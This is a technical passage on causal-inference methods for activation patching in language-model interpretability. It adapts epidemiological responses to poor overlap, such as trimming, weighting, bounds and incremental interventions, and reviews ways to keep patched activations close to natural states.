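An average over prompts can hide sudden changes within individual prompts. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six heads from the IOI circuit towards their corrupted values and found that the average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The average could look just as smooth if a pathway switched on abruptly at a different step for each prompt.

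## Respond when support is poor

Suppose a researcher patches one attention head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. A patch succeeds if the model switches to the answer the hypothesis predicts. The researcher then checks support and finds that 300 of the patched states are unlike anything in the reference distribution.

| Patched states | Pairs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 700 | 420 | 60% |
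| Unsupported | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| All | 1,000 | 705 | 70.5% |

The pooled rate of 70.5% is correct as a response claim. The natural-mechanism question is how often the patch would succeed if later layers processed every patched state as they process natural ones. The 300 unsupported pairs may not help answer that question, and they have by far the highest success rate. Their high rate could be due to a hidden pathway or to something harmless, such as very different prompts producing both less natural states and clearer effects.

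Epidemiologists developed several methods for handling poor overlap in studies where the outcome of an unsupported treatment is missing. In a network, the outcome is available but may come from the wrong mechanism. The network versions below are therefore proposals by analogy, and the medical evidence applies only to the original methods.

### Find out how serious the gap is

Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, start with a diagnosis. Their tool is the parametric bootstrap:

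1. Fit models of the treatment and the outcome to the real data.
2. Pretend that these models are the truth, so that the true effect is known.
3. Generate many artificial data sets from them and run the planned analysis on each.
4. Compare the average estimate with the known effect. A large difference means that the gaps in the data could seriously bias the analysis.

A researcher could run the planned patching analysis on a model whose mechanism is known, such as one in which Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways. If the analysis leads the researcher to mistake a planted pathway for the normal mechanism, it could lead to the same mistake on the model under study.

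Petersen and colleagues then review four responses. An analyst can adjust for fewer patient characteristics, summarise the effect in a way that relies less on rare treatment levels, restrict the sample, or change the intervention. All four replace the original question with a somewhat different one that the analyst can answer from the data. Petersen and colleagues want analysts to make this trade-off systematically.

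The first two responses need care in a network. Adjusting for fewer characteristics means leaving part of the context out of the support check, which is reasonable only if later layers don't combine that part with the value at the site. The second response could apply when an experimenter moves the replacement value in steps. The experimenter could fit a trend mainly to the supported steps, which would describe the effect of small changes, and report the rest of the curve separately.

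Running more prompts can fill a random gap in support, but not a deterministic one. *Positivity* (2022) relates this distinction to whether unlimited data would settle the question and whether the available data can.

### Drop the unsupported pairs

In the illustration, trimming leaves 700 of the 1,000 pairs, and the patch succeeds on 60% of them. This rate holds for the full set only if the patch would succeed equally often, through the normal mechanism, on the 300 pairs that the researcher dropped.

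In treatment studies, the main attraction of trimming is precision. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, explain this with a study of men and women. If n people in a group each have probability e of treatment, and outcomes are equally noisy throughout, the estimated effect in that group has a variance of

σ² / (n · e(1 − e))

where σ² is the variance of individual outcomes. Suppose there are 500 men with e = 0.5 and 500 women with e = 0.01. The variance is 0.008σ² for the effect among men and about 0.053σ² for the average effect among everyone. Dropping half the sample therefore cuts the variance by a factor of more than six, but the estimate no longer says anything about women.

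The best cut-off depends on how the treatment probabilities are distributed. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, found that dropping everyone whose estimated probability of treatment is below 0.1 or above 0.9 is close to the best rule for a wide range of distributions.

Trimming can remove most of a study's sample. On a well-known data set about job training, the optimal version dropped 2,363 of 2,675 people, because most of the untreated people were very different from the trainees. Crump and colleagues acknowledge having no special interest in the people who remain. They defend the method partly by arguing that a reliable answer about some people can be more useful than an unreliable one about everyone.

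*Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2016) objects that results can be sensitive to the cut-off for excluding cases and that the remaining population may be hard to describe. Exclusion is also a problem if the effect differs between the cases kept and those excluded. *Augmented Weighted Estimators Dealing with Practical Positivity Violation to Causal inferences* (Wang, Tuss and Qi, 2019) discusses schools that hired new teachers from only one of two training routes. Excluding these schools makes sense if they could never hire from the other route. If they could have but didn't, and the routes compare differently there than at other schools, excluding them gives a misleading answer about schools in general.

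The 0.1 to 0.9 rule doesn't carry over directly to networks, because it is meant to limit random error, which an experimenter can usually reduce by running more prompts. Crump and colleagues also choose whom to drop without looking at outcomes, and that practice is more useful here. The proposed network version is to fix the support threshold before seeing any patch results, drop the pairs beyond it, and describe the remaining pairs by features a reader can check. For instance, if the 300 unsupported pairs all came from 4 of 15 templates, the claim would cover the other 11.

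### Why distance can keep the wrong pairs

Filtering interventions by a distance threshold at the site can increase the share of successes that depend on a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen found that successes through planted pathways were often closer to natural states than genuine successes were. As an invented example, suppose 100 successes are genuine and 100 depend on a hidden pathway. If the threshold keeps 50 of the genuine successes and 80 of the others, the share that depends on the pathway rises from 50% to 62%.

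Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges is a better test, at least for pathways that push individual neurons outside those ranges. Researchers should keep every pair and count a success only if it still occurs with clamping. Dropping the pairs that fail would select cases by their outcome, because only pairs that succeeded without clamping can fail this test.

In the illustration, suppose that clamping reverses 20 of the 420 supported successes and 200 of the 285 unsupported ones. That leaves 485 successes, or 48.5% of all 1,000 pairs. If the researcher instead dropped the 220 pairs that failed the test, the rate would be 485 out of 780, or 62%. The first figure covers the original population, although it is subject to the limits of the clamping test.

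### Cap the largest weights

Weighting lets an epidemiologist keep everyone in the study. In the most common version, each person's weight is 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received. A treated patient who had a 2% chance of treatment therefore counts as 50 people, and a few such patients can dominate the result. Weight truncation limits their influence by reducing every weight above a cap to that cap.

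In *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting* (2011), Lee, Lessler and Stuart tested truncation, which they call trimming although it drops nobody. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 500 people for each of three scenarios. In the hardest, the probability of treatment depended on interactions and squared terms that their logistic regression left out. Capping the weights at the 87th percentile cut the bias from 30.3% of the true effect to 6.5%.

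With random forests, which model such terms automatically, truncation at the best cap reduced the bias only from 11.6% to 9.0%. Boosted trees, another flexible method, did not benefit. With every method, lowering the cap below the best level increased the bias substantially.

The largest weight was 177 with random forests and 98 with logistic regression, yet truncation mainly helped logistic regression, so large weights alone don't explain these results. Lee and colleagues conclude that analysts should concentrate on modelling the treatment better. They also warn that without a rule for choosing the cap, a researcher could pick one that gives the result they want.

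Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, studied treatments that are possible but rare. One simulation followed patients with HIV. In its most closely examined setting, about 90% of patients always started treatment if their count of a type of immune cell was below 400 at a checkup, so untreated patients with low counts were scarce. The true immediate effect of treatment on the log-odds of death was −1.5. Across 1,000 data sets of 500 patients, the estimates were as follows:

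| Weights moved to the nearest limit | Average estimate | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.82 | −0.32 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Below the 1st or above the 99th percentile | −1.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Below the 5th or above the 95th percentile | −0.27 | 1.23 | 0.47 | 1.32 |

The last column is the root mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation. Mild truncation reduced it by about a third. Stronger truncation gave the least variable estimates, but those estimates missed most of the effect. Spreafico explains that patients with extreme weights are rare but informative, and that reducing their weight can change which population the estimate describes. In a second simulation, where patients could stop treatment, strong truncation was less harmful. Spreafico recommends trying several caps on the weights and reporting how the result changes.

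Weights could enter a network experiment if the researcher wanted the patched states to represent natural ones. With e(h) as the earlier classifier score, the estimated probability that state h came from an intervention, each patched state gets the weight

(1 − e(h)) / e(h)

A patched state with a score of 0.95 gets a weight of about 0.05, while one with a score of 0.01 gets a weight of 99. Truncation would cap the weight of 99, but experimenters can do better by running more patches that produce similar states. Truncation therefore seems the least useful of these responses for networks.

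### Give more weight to the best-supported cases

Li and colleagues avoid extreme weights by choosing a different population. Their overlap weights count each person in proportion to the probability of being in the opposite group. Suppose 100 similar patients each had a 90% chance of treatment, and 90 received it. Each treated patient gets a weight of 0.1 and each untreated patient a weight of 0.9, so each group has a total weight of 9.

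Patients with treatment probability e therefore get an average weight proportional to e(1 − e), which is 0.25 at e = 0.5, 0.09 at e = 0.1 and about 0.01 at e = 0.01. The estimate mostly describes patients who could plausibly have received either treatment. If outcomes are equally noisy for all patients, no other weights that balance the two groups give a more precise estimate in large samples.

Crump and colleagues had already derived these weights in *Moving the Goalposts*, where they treated the resulting population as a way to gain precision. Li and colleagues argue that this population is often the one of most interest, because it consists of patients whom clinicians disagree about how to treat. That argument has no obvious counterpart in networks, because nobody needs to choose between a natural and an intervened state. For networks, these weights are therefore only a smoother form of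 trimming.

The proposed network version gives each patched state the weight 1 − e(h). Suppose the classifier gives each supported state in the illustration a score of 0.5 and each unsupported state a score of 0.95. The supported pairs then have a total weight of 350 and the unsupported pairs a total weight of 15, and the weighted success rate is

(0.60 · 350 + 0.95 · 15) / 365 = 61.4%

This is close to the trimmed rate and doesn't need a sharp threshold, but it depends on the classifier, which can miss the same unusual combinations as a distance measure.

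### Predict the unsupported results from the others

Model-based extrapolation keeps the original population. The analyst fits a model where both treatments occur and uses it to fill in the missing outcomes elsewhere. This assumes that the model also holds there, and the estimate can be biased if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues use this method for schools that hired from only one training route, and prove that the estimate approaches the true value in large samples if the missing outcomes for those schools are estimated correctly.

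Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026) combine extrapolation with trimming in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*. A doubly robust estimator uses one model of who receives treatment and another of the outcome, and it works in large samples if either model is right. Ma and colleagues simulated 10,000 data sets in which only the treatment model was right. Without trimming, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time. Trimming at a threshold of 0.10 reduced this to 34%, because the treatment model could no longer correct the outcome model's errors among the dropped cases.

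They restored the figure to about 95% by using a polynomial to estimate what the dropped cases would have contributed. In a study of retirement savings, the standard method estimated that taking part in a savings plan reduced a household's financial assets by $13,042, because two people had effective weights of about 31 and 98. The corrected method estimated an increase of $8,864, in line with earlier research.

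In a network, the researcher could fit a model to the supported patches that predicts success from, say, how far the patch moves the activation along a chosen direction. Suppose this model predicts a success rate of 65% for the 300 unsupported pairs. The estimate for all 1,000 pairs is then

0.7 · 60% + 0.3 · 65% = 61.5%

The experimenter can also compare the prediction with the observed result. The patch succeeded on 95% of the unsupported pairs, 90 more successes than the predictive model gave. Either that model extrapolates badly or the network computes its answer differently on those pairs. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show which pairs to examine with clamping.

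### Calculate the best and worst cases

Bounds avoid the need for a model. Li and colleagues mention that the economist Charles Manski derived bounds on average treatment effects in 1990 for outcomes that have a minimum and a maximum. In the illustration, let q be the unknown rate at which the patch would succeed on the unsupported pairs through the normal mechanism. The rate for all pairs is

r = 0.7 · 0.60 + 0.3 · q = 0.42 + 0.3q

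q must lie between 0 and 1, so r must lie between 42% and 72%. The pooled rate of 70.5% is near the top of this range because it counts every unsupported success as one that the normal mechanism would have produced.

The range is 30 percentage points wide because 30% of the pairs are unsupported. If only 5% were unsupported, it would be 5 points wide. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) derives bounds with this property for treatment studies, along with confidence intervals that also allow for random error. Running more prompts of the same kind would reduce the random error but wouldn't narrow the bounds.

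Bounds can be more useful when the researcher has a particular claim in mind. For the claim that the patch works through the normal mechanism on more than half the pairs, q would have to exceed

(0.50 − 0.42) / 0.3 = 0.27

The claim therefore holds if at least 27% of the unsupported pairs would succeed normally. This is an assumption, though readers may find it easy to believe. By contrast, no value of q supports a claim that the patch works normally on 75% of pairs.

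Lu and Basu (2024) suggest a less extreme approach for studies that apply results from one group of people to another. They divide the target population into people whom the study represents well, poorly or not at all. They estimate the effect for the first group. For the rest, they use sensitivity parameters, which are explicit assumptions that the analyst can vary. A network researcher could likewise vary q from 0.4 to 0.8, for example, which gives a rate between 54% and 66%.

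All these ranges assume that the 420 supported successes are genuine. If 20 of them depended on a hidden pathway, the lower end would be 40%. The method also needs a score with fixed limits, such as success or the probability of a token. The logit difference would not work because it has no maximum or minimum.

### Ask about a smaller change

The responses so far keep the original intervention. Petersen and colleagues' fourth option is to change it. Instead of asking what would happen if everyone received a treatment, Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, asks what would happen if everyone's odds of receiving it changed by the same factor. If π is a person's current probability of treatment and δ is the factor, the new probability is

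q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π)

Doubling the odds (δ = 2) has these effects:

| Current probability | Probability after doubling the odds | Probability if everyone is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 1 |

Someone who could never receive the treatment still doesn't receive it, and someone with a 1% chance has slightly less than a 2% chance. Overlap is unnecessary because of how the average outcome combines the two treatments. For patients with the same characteristics, it is

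q · (average outcome if treated) + (1 − q) · (average outcome if untreated)

When π is 0, q is also 0, so the unknown outcome under treatment drops out. The method still requires exchangeability and consistency.

Analysts usually plot the result for many values of δ. As δ grows, the intervention approaches a rule that treats everyone who has any chance of treatment. *A practical illustration of the importance of realistic individualized treatment rules* examines the effect of vigorous exercise on mortality in older people, where such a rule is more sensible to study than having everyone exercise. Comparing everyone exercising with no one exercising requires every person to have some chance of exercising, which is unrealistic for those in very poor health.

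In *Incremental causal effects*, Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021) consider the approach especially useful for treatments that patients may receive at several points in time, where overlap is more likely to fail. With ten time points, there are 1,024 possible sequences of treatment and no treatment. Kennedy calculates that even a randomized trial would need nearly 12,000 patients to have a 99% chance of including every sequence. Incremental effects describe how outcomes vary with the amount of treatment, but Kennedy says they are less useful for deciding who should get it.

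Activations are usually continuous, so the network version needs a more general form. *Nonparametric Estimation of Conditional Incremental Effects* (2022) points out that Kennedy's shift is an exponential tilt, which multiplies the probability of each value by an exponential factor and rescales the results to add up to 1. By analogy, an experimenter could tilt the natural distribution for the same context towards higher values and draw replacement values from it. Suppose a feature is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability in some context. Multiplying the probability of each value v by 2ᵛ and rescaling gives probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The average rises from 2 to about 2.43, and every replacement is still a value that occurs in that context.

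This guarantee can prevent the intervention from changing the activation at all. In the earlier network with two equal units, a is always 4 when b is 4, so if the context includes b, a tilted distribution still gives a = 4. The intervention then can't show whether the network uses a or b. Because a zero effect might mean only that the activation could not vary, the experimenter should also report how much the replacement values differed from the originals.

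Modified treatment policies are a related approach. They set each person's new treatment according to the treatment that the person would otherwise have received, for example by reducing every dose by 10%. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* states the weaker overlap condition that such interventions need. Write g(a | c) for the probability that the intervention assigns treatment a in context c, and f(a | c) for the natural probability. Then

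if g(a | c) > 0, then f(a | c) > 0

must hold in every context that can arise under the intervention. Reducing doses by 10% meets this condition if patients in the same situation sometimes receive the lower dose anyway. It doesn't matter whether they ever receive no dose at all.

A planned change may still take some people outside the support. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Continuous Interventions through Data-Adaptive Strategies* (2025) assigns those people the nearest supported value and reports a non-overlap ratio, which summarises how much of the population lacks support for the planned value. In simulations, the method reduced bias when overlap was poor and gave the standard estimate when overlap was good. It also worked on data from a trial of HIV treatment for children in Zambia and Uganda.

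For a network, the experimenter could likewise replace each unsupported value with the nearest value that is natural in context. If the planned value is 8 and the natural range is 1 to 5, the experimenter would write 5. In the illustration, this would alter 300 of the 1,000 patches, and the new success rate would measure the effect of this gentler intervention instead of the original one. The rule can be ambiguous when natural values form clusters. For example, if a feature is always +1 or −1, both values are equally close to 0, and they may have opposite effects.

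### A decision procedure

These steps combine the responses for use on a network. They are a proposal that researchers would need to test on models with known mechanisms.

1. For a response claim, report the result for all the interventions you ran, and say which states they produced. The remaining steps are for natural-mechanism claims.
2. Run more inputs from the reference distribution and repeat the support check. If similar states now turn up naturally, the gap was random and the original question can stand.
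3. If the gap remains, decide whether the claim needs to cover the unsupported cases. If it doesn't, trim them using a threshold that you chose before seeing the patch results, and rewrite the claim for the cases that remain.
4. If the claim does need to cover them, calculate bounds with a score that has fixed limits. If the claim is true at both ends of the range, the unsupported cases can't overturn it.
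5. If the claim is true at only one end, work out how often the unsupported cases would have to succeed normally. Use clamping and a model fitted to the supported cases to judge whether that is plausible.
6. If it is still unclear, switch to a tilted distribution or the nearest supported value. State the new question, and report how many replacement values changed and by how much.
7. Whichever response you choose, test the supported successes for hidden pathways as well. If any depend on one, recalculate the bounds from step 4.
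8. Measure the component's interaction with the rest of the network on the cases you kept. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat a large interaction as a sign that conclusions depend on the prompts. If you find one, do not assume that the component has the same effect on the cases you dropped.
9. Publish the pooled result beside the adjusted one, with the number of cases you dropped or altered and the threshold you used.

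## Design interventions that stay close to natural states

Every response to poor support has drawbacks, but an experimenter can sometimes avoid them by choosing an intervention that produces more natural states. The options below start with those that require the fewest assumptions about what natural states look like.

### Edit the input

The safest option is to leave the activations alone and change the prompt. The network then computes every activation itself, so the whole state is natural as long as the new prompt belongs to the reference distribution. (It may not. Changing "Thursday" to "Tuesday" in a sentence about Thanksgiving produces text that hardly anyone writes.)

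By changing only the input, the experimenter can't tell where in the network the effect arises. Changing the giver's name in an IOI sentence alters the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, the name movers and many other components at once, and the logit difference reflects all of these changes. In the earlier network with two equal units, a and b, no change of input can separate their effects.

Patching can reproduce an input edit exactly. If two prompts have the same number of tokens and the experimenter copies the whole residual stream from one to the other at every position after some layer, the later layers receive the same input as they would on the source prompt, so the model produces that prompt's output. Narrowing the patch to one position or one head makes the experiment informative about location, but it also creates combinations of activations that no prompt produces.

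### Copy activations from matched contexts

A compromise is to patch a single site, but only with activations from prompts that match the current one in everything except the variable under study.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, provide evidence of how much the surrounding text affects activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average activations for the seven days of the week form a ring in calendar order. They took 16-token excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and recorded the activation at that last token. In the plane of the ring, activations for the same day typically scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. They then made six copies of each excerpt, one ending in each of the other weekdays, and subtracted the average activation across all seven versions. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii.

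The preceding text had therefore mostly shifted all seven days together. A "Friday" activation from an unrelated excerpt also brings in that excerpt's shift. Using an activation from the original excerpt with only the weekday changed avoids this.

Liu and Chen matched their prompt pairs in this way, and their clamping test flagged none of the successful full patches in unmodified models.

A patching experiment can't test the effect of a variable that matching holds fixed. If the two prompts must be equally difficult, the patch can't show whether the site carries information about difficulty. If they must agree on everything that determines the site's activation, the replacement equals the original and the patch does nothing. It makes sense to match the prompts on whatever later layers probably combine with the site, and to let the variable in the claim differ. For some claims no such match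 exists, because the variable to be matched and the variable to be tested always change together in the reference distribution.

### Train the intervention towards natural states

DAS training rewards a direction for producing the right output and ignores how natural the resulting state is. Grant and colleagues add a second objective, the counterfactual latent loss, which pulls each intervened state towards a natural target. They build the target as follows:

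1. Use the hypothesised algorithm to work out what value each of its variables should have after the swap.
2. Find natural inputs on which the algorithm's variables already have those values, and record the activations at the site.
3. Average these m activations to get the target, h_CL = (h₁ + … + h_m) / m.

For an intervened state ĥ, the loss is

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where cos is the cosine similarity. Training minimises L_DAS + ε · L_CL, where L_DAS is the usual loss on the output and ε sets the strength of the pull.

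The earlier DAS swap produced (4.2, 2.6). If the target is (2.5, 4), the squared distance is 4.85 and the cosine is 0.90, so the loss is 2.43 − 0.45 = 1.98. A swap that landed exactly on the target would have a loss of −0.5, the lowest possible value.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small ε brought the intervened states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Grant and colleagues then tested a version that applies the loss only within the subspaces that DAS assigns to the algorithm's variables. They trained a small network to sort artificial activations into ten classes. Two correlated features defined the classes, and 16 other dimensions held noise. Along the two features, the earth mover's distance was 0.032 for DAS trained on outputs alone and 0.007 for DAS trained on the new loss alone. Accuracy on held-out classes was 99.7% and 99.9% respectively,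 so making the states more natural did not reduce accuracy.

They also split the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced group, then trained on one and tested on the other. The new loss transferred better. In a regression over 30 results, larger earth mover's distances during training were associated with lower accuracy on the other group (R² = 0.73). Distance is therefore a useful warning sign in this setting, but the result doesn't show that unnatural states caused the poor transfer, because the new loss may have helped for some other reason.

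The target is an average of natural states, which need not itself be natural. In Grant and colleagues' small circuit, the circuit answers B when given the class A average, so an intervention that hit this target perfectly would fail. The method also needs natural examples of the combination that the swap is meant to create, and if the required values never occur together, there is nothing to average. Grant and colleagues say that less divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

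### Penalise unnatural computation in later layers

Liu and Chen applied the penalty after the intervention site. They took the natural activations of later MLPs that go with the intended answer, and used PCA to find the directions that account for 99% of the variance. During DAS training on GPT-2 small, they penalised the share of each activation in those MLPs that lay outside these directions. They tested this on their models with planted pathways.

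The table gives results for the gender task. "Through pathways" is the pathway-dominated share of successes.

| Search and pathway family | Success rate | With penalty | Through pathways | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, silent | 98.0% | 87.0% | 98.5% | 4.5% |
| DAS, hijack | 94.0% | 88.0% | 100% | 4.7% |
| DAS, distributed | 96.0% | 89.0% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Restricted DAS, silent | 52.5% | 41.0% | 100% | 100% |
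| Restricted DAS, hijack | 66.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Restricted DAS, distributed | 34.5% | 30.0% | 100% | 92.3% |

With the penalty, ordinary DAS switched almost entirely to the model's own mechanism, and its success rate fell by only 6 to 11 points. Restricted DAS had no such mechanism to switch to, because it could not use the main directions of the natural signal. It succeeded less often under the penalty, but nearly all its remaining successes still came through the pathways. The penalty can therefore direct a search towards a natural mechanism if one exists, but success under the penalty is not evidence that one does.

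The in-range family would have been a harder test, but in these runs ordinary DAS didn't rely on in-range pathways even without the penalty. The experiment therefore can't show whether the penalty would have prevented it from doing so. Liu and Chen tried the method only on GPT-2, with pathways at a single layer.

### Erase a concept along local directions

The remaining methods explicitly model where natural activations lie. The usual idea is that these activations lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the activation space.

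Concept erasure tries to remove one kind of information from an activation, such as a person's gender, and leave the rest intact. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, restrict each edit to directions in which nearby natural activations vary:

1. Train a classifier to predict the concept from the activations, and find the direction in which its prediction for a given activation changes fastest.
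2. Find the natural activations nearest to the one being edited, and use PCA to get the main directions in which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the classifier's direction that lies along these local directions, with more weight on those that vary most.
4. Remove some of the activation's component along the result. Limit the move to a fixed fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.
5. Repeat, retraining the classifier every eight rounds to catch information that the earlier edits missed.

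The language experiments covered 13 models and three concepts, for a total of 39 settings. They measured leakage, the number of percentage points by which a newly trained classifier beats always guessing the most common label. An edit counted only if it lowered accuracy on a second concept, which was supposed to survive, by no more than one point. Under that limit, adding MANCE after LEACE, a standard linear erasure method, cut average leakage from 19.1 points to 1.5.

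Avitan and colleagues tested whether the local directions were responsible by comparing their best version, which was restricted to those directions, with one that moved freely through activation space. At the one-point limit, the free version leaked 5.7 points and met the limit in 20 of the 39 settings, while the restricted version leaked 1.6 points and met it in 33. They credit the manifold constraint. But the free version also used one step size for every activation, while the restricted version adapts the step to each neighbourhood, so either difference could explain part of the gap.

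For patching, the larger problem is that these results come from classifiers applied to the edited activations. They measure what information remains, but not how a language model behaves when it continues from those activations. An activation with no gender information may also be unnatural in context, for example in the middle of a sentence about a king.

### Steer along a fitted curve

Ordinary steering moves an activation in a straight line, which can take it off a curved manifold. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steer along the curve instead. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded activations at layer 28 of 32. They reduced these to 64 dimensions, averaged them for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages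 in calendar order. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, they patched in 50 points along the curve, one at a time.

Steering along the straight line often made the model's answer jump between days that aren't neighbours, while steering along the curve moved probability through the days in order. To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's natural output probabilities and calculated how far the steered outputs were from it on average. On weekdays the distance was 0.93 for straight lines and 0.34 for the curve. Over four tasks, the curve reduced the distance by a factor of 2.8 on average.

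They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural output curve. The resulting paths bent with the activation curve. For weekdays, the activation curve accounted for 77% of the variation in these paths, compared with 42% for a straight line.

The method needs labels and a known order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) replaces both with a trained encoder, a network that maps activations to a space where distances match the differences between the model's outputs. The steering path is the shortest by that measure. The paper uses the instruction-tuned version of the same model on the same four tasks. The table compares its distances from natural outputs with the original ones, and lower is better.

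| Task | Original: straight | Original: curve | Later: straight | Later: curve | Later: encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The encoder gave much more natural outputs on the two tasks with few possible answers and less natural ones on the other two. Surprisingly, the fitted curve had almost no advantage over the straight line in the later study, perhaps partly because neither worked well there. On the weekday task, the model's top answer was a weekday at only 4% to 5% of the points along these paths. The comparison with the encoder is also uneven, as Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge, because the encoder method replaced the whole activation and the other two replaced only a 64-dimensional part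 of it. So it is still uncertain how much following a curve helps.

### What lies between the data points

The fitted curve passes through seven averages, one for each weekday, and interpolates between them. Gupta and colleagues asked whether the network ever uses the interpolated parts. They fitted the same kind of curve but steered at layer 2, which leaves many more layers to process the result. The output now changed in steps, barely moving near each weekday and then changing quickly on the way to the next. They suggest that steering at layer 28 looks smooth because so little computation is left before the output.

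They also looked for inputs whose activations might naturally fall between two days. Time of day was a good candidate, since late on Monday is close to Tuesday. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather moved it by similar amounts. When they steered halfway to the next day and asked the model to predict an hour, the prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size in a direction that does encode time changed the prediction by one to two hours. Sentences that expressed doubt between two days didn't fill the gaps either, and in ordinary web text the activations formed seven clusters after the shared effect of context was removed.

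The points between days are thus on the fitted manifold but probably outside the support. The same problem arises with the feature that is always +1 or −1, whose average of 0 never occurs. Weekdays may be an unusually bad case because there are only seven, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work. They caution that researchers don't fully understand why natural activations tend to lie where small changes have little effect. Still, anyone who steers along a fitted curve should check that real inputs produce activations along the part they use. Moving all the way from one day's average to another's is easier to defend than stopping halfway.

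### Let a generative model repair the activation

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, avoid choosing a shape for the manifold. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples in small steps, on one billion residual stream activations from web text. To repair a steered activation, they rescale it, mix it with an equal amount of noise,

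z = 0.5 · steered + 0.5 · noise

and let the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The result should keep the general meaning of the edit and lose the features that no natural activation has. More noise gives the model more freedom to correct the activation, but also destroys more of the original.

The main test used 500 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A language model scored each output for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. The repair step improved the trade-off between the two, both in this test and when a chat model was steered towards personality traits such as "evil".

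Fluent text is only indirect evidence that activations are natural. Luo and colleagues compared activations directly using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much the averages and covariances of two sets differ. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, activations from their largest diffusion model were 0.53 from real ones, compared with 1.99 for sparse autoencoder reconstructions and 0.22 between two sets of real activations. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the distances were 5.93 for the diffusion model, 6.91 for the autoencoder and 2.60 between real sets. The diffusion model's activations were therefore close to real ones in the smaller network, but only modestly closer than the autoencoder's in the larger one, where most of the steering took place.

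A bigger limitation for patching experiments is that the diffusion model processes each token's activation separately, without access to the rest of the prompt. It can move an activation towards values that occur somewhere in web text, but those values may not fit the prompt being studied. It therefore addresses separate support but not joint support.

Repair can also change what an ablation means. Suppose an experimenter tries to remove the information in the feature that is always +1 or −1 by setting it to 0. A perfect repair would move it to +1 or −1, its only natural values. The experimenter has then unintentionally resampled the feature, and half the time the network receives false information. Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to reduce this spoofing.

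### Natural-looking states can still mislead

All of these methods except editing the input rely on an approximate measure of naturalness, usually applied to one activation at one token. A state can therefore score as natural on that measure and still activate a hidden pathway.

Penalising distance from natural states at the intervention site might even make the search more likely to find a hidden pathway, because Liu and Chen's wrong-mechanism successes often lay closer to natural states than genuine ones did. Penalising distance at later layers avoids this problem, but a test on those layers' activations is then no longer an independent check, because training has already pushed them towards their natural values. It would be better to keep something out of training for the test, such as different layers, attention patterns or new kinds of prompt.

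### Flexible maps can fit almost any hypothesis

DAS trains a rotation, so it can find only flat subspaces. If the network stores a variable along a curve, a researcher might replace the rotation with a more flexible invertible function. The researcher would apply the function to the activation, replace part of the result with the corresponding part from another input, then apply the inverse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the function is unrestricted, this method can align a network with any algorithm for its task.

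The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network solves the task. Every layer must keep different inputs distinguishable and, for each possible output, have a state that leads to it. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables. These conditions suggest roughly how the alignment works. Because the activations identify the inputs, a flexible enough function can compute the algorithm's answer after the swap and map the activations to a state that makes the network give that answer.

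The theorem holds even if every swapped part comes from a real input, so natural replacement values don't prevent the problem. Requiring the final state to be natural wouldn't solve it either, because a function could turn each swap into an exact copy of an activation from some prompt with the required answer. Each activation would be natural on its own, and the accuracy could be perfect regardless of the intermediate steps in the hypothesis.

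Sutter and colleagues showed that such functions can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on IOI, using an algorithm that stores the order of the names. With a flexible function, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer flexible function was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even before that point. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own and came close to perfect only once training had finished.

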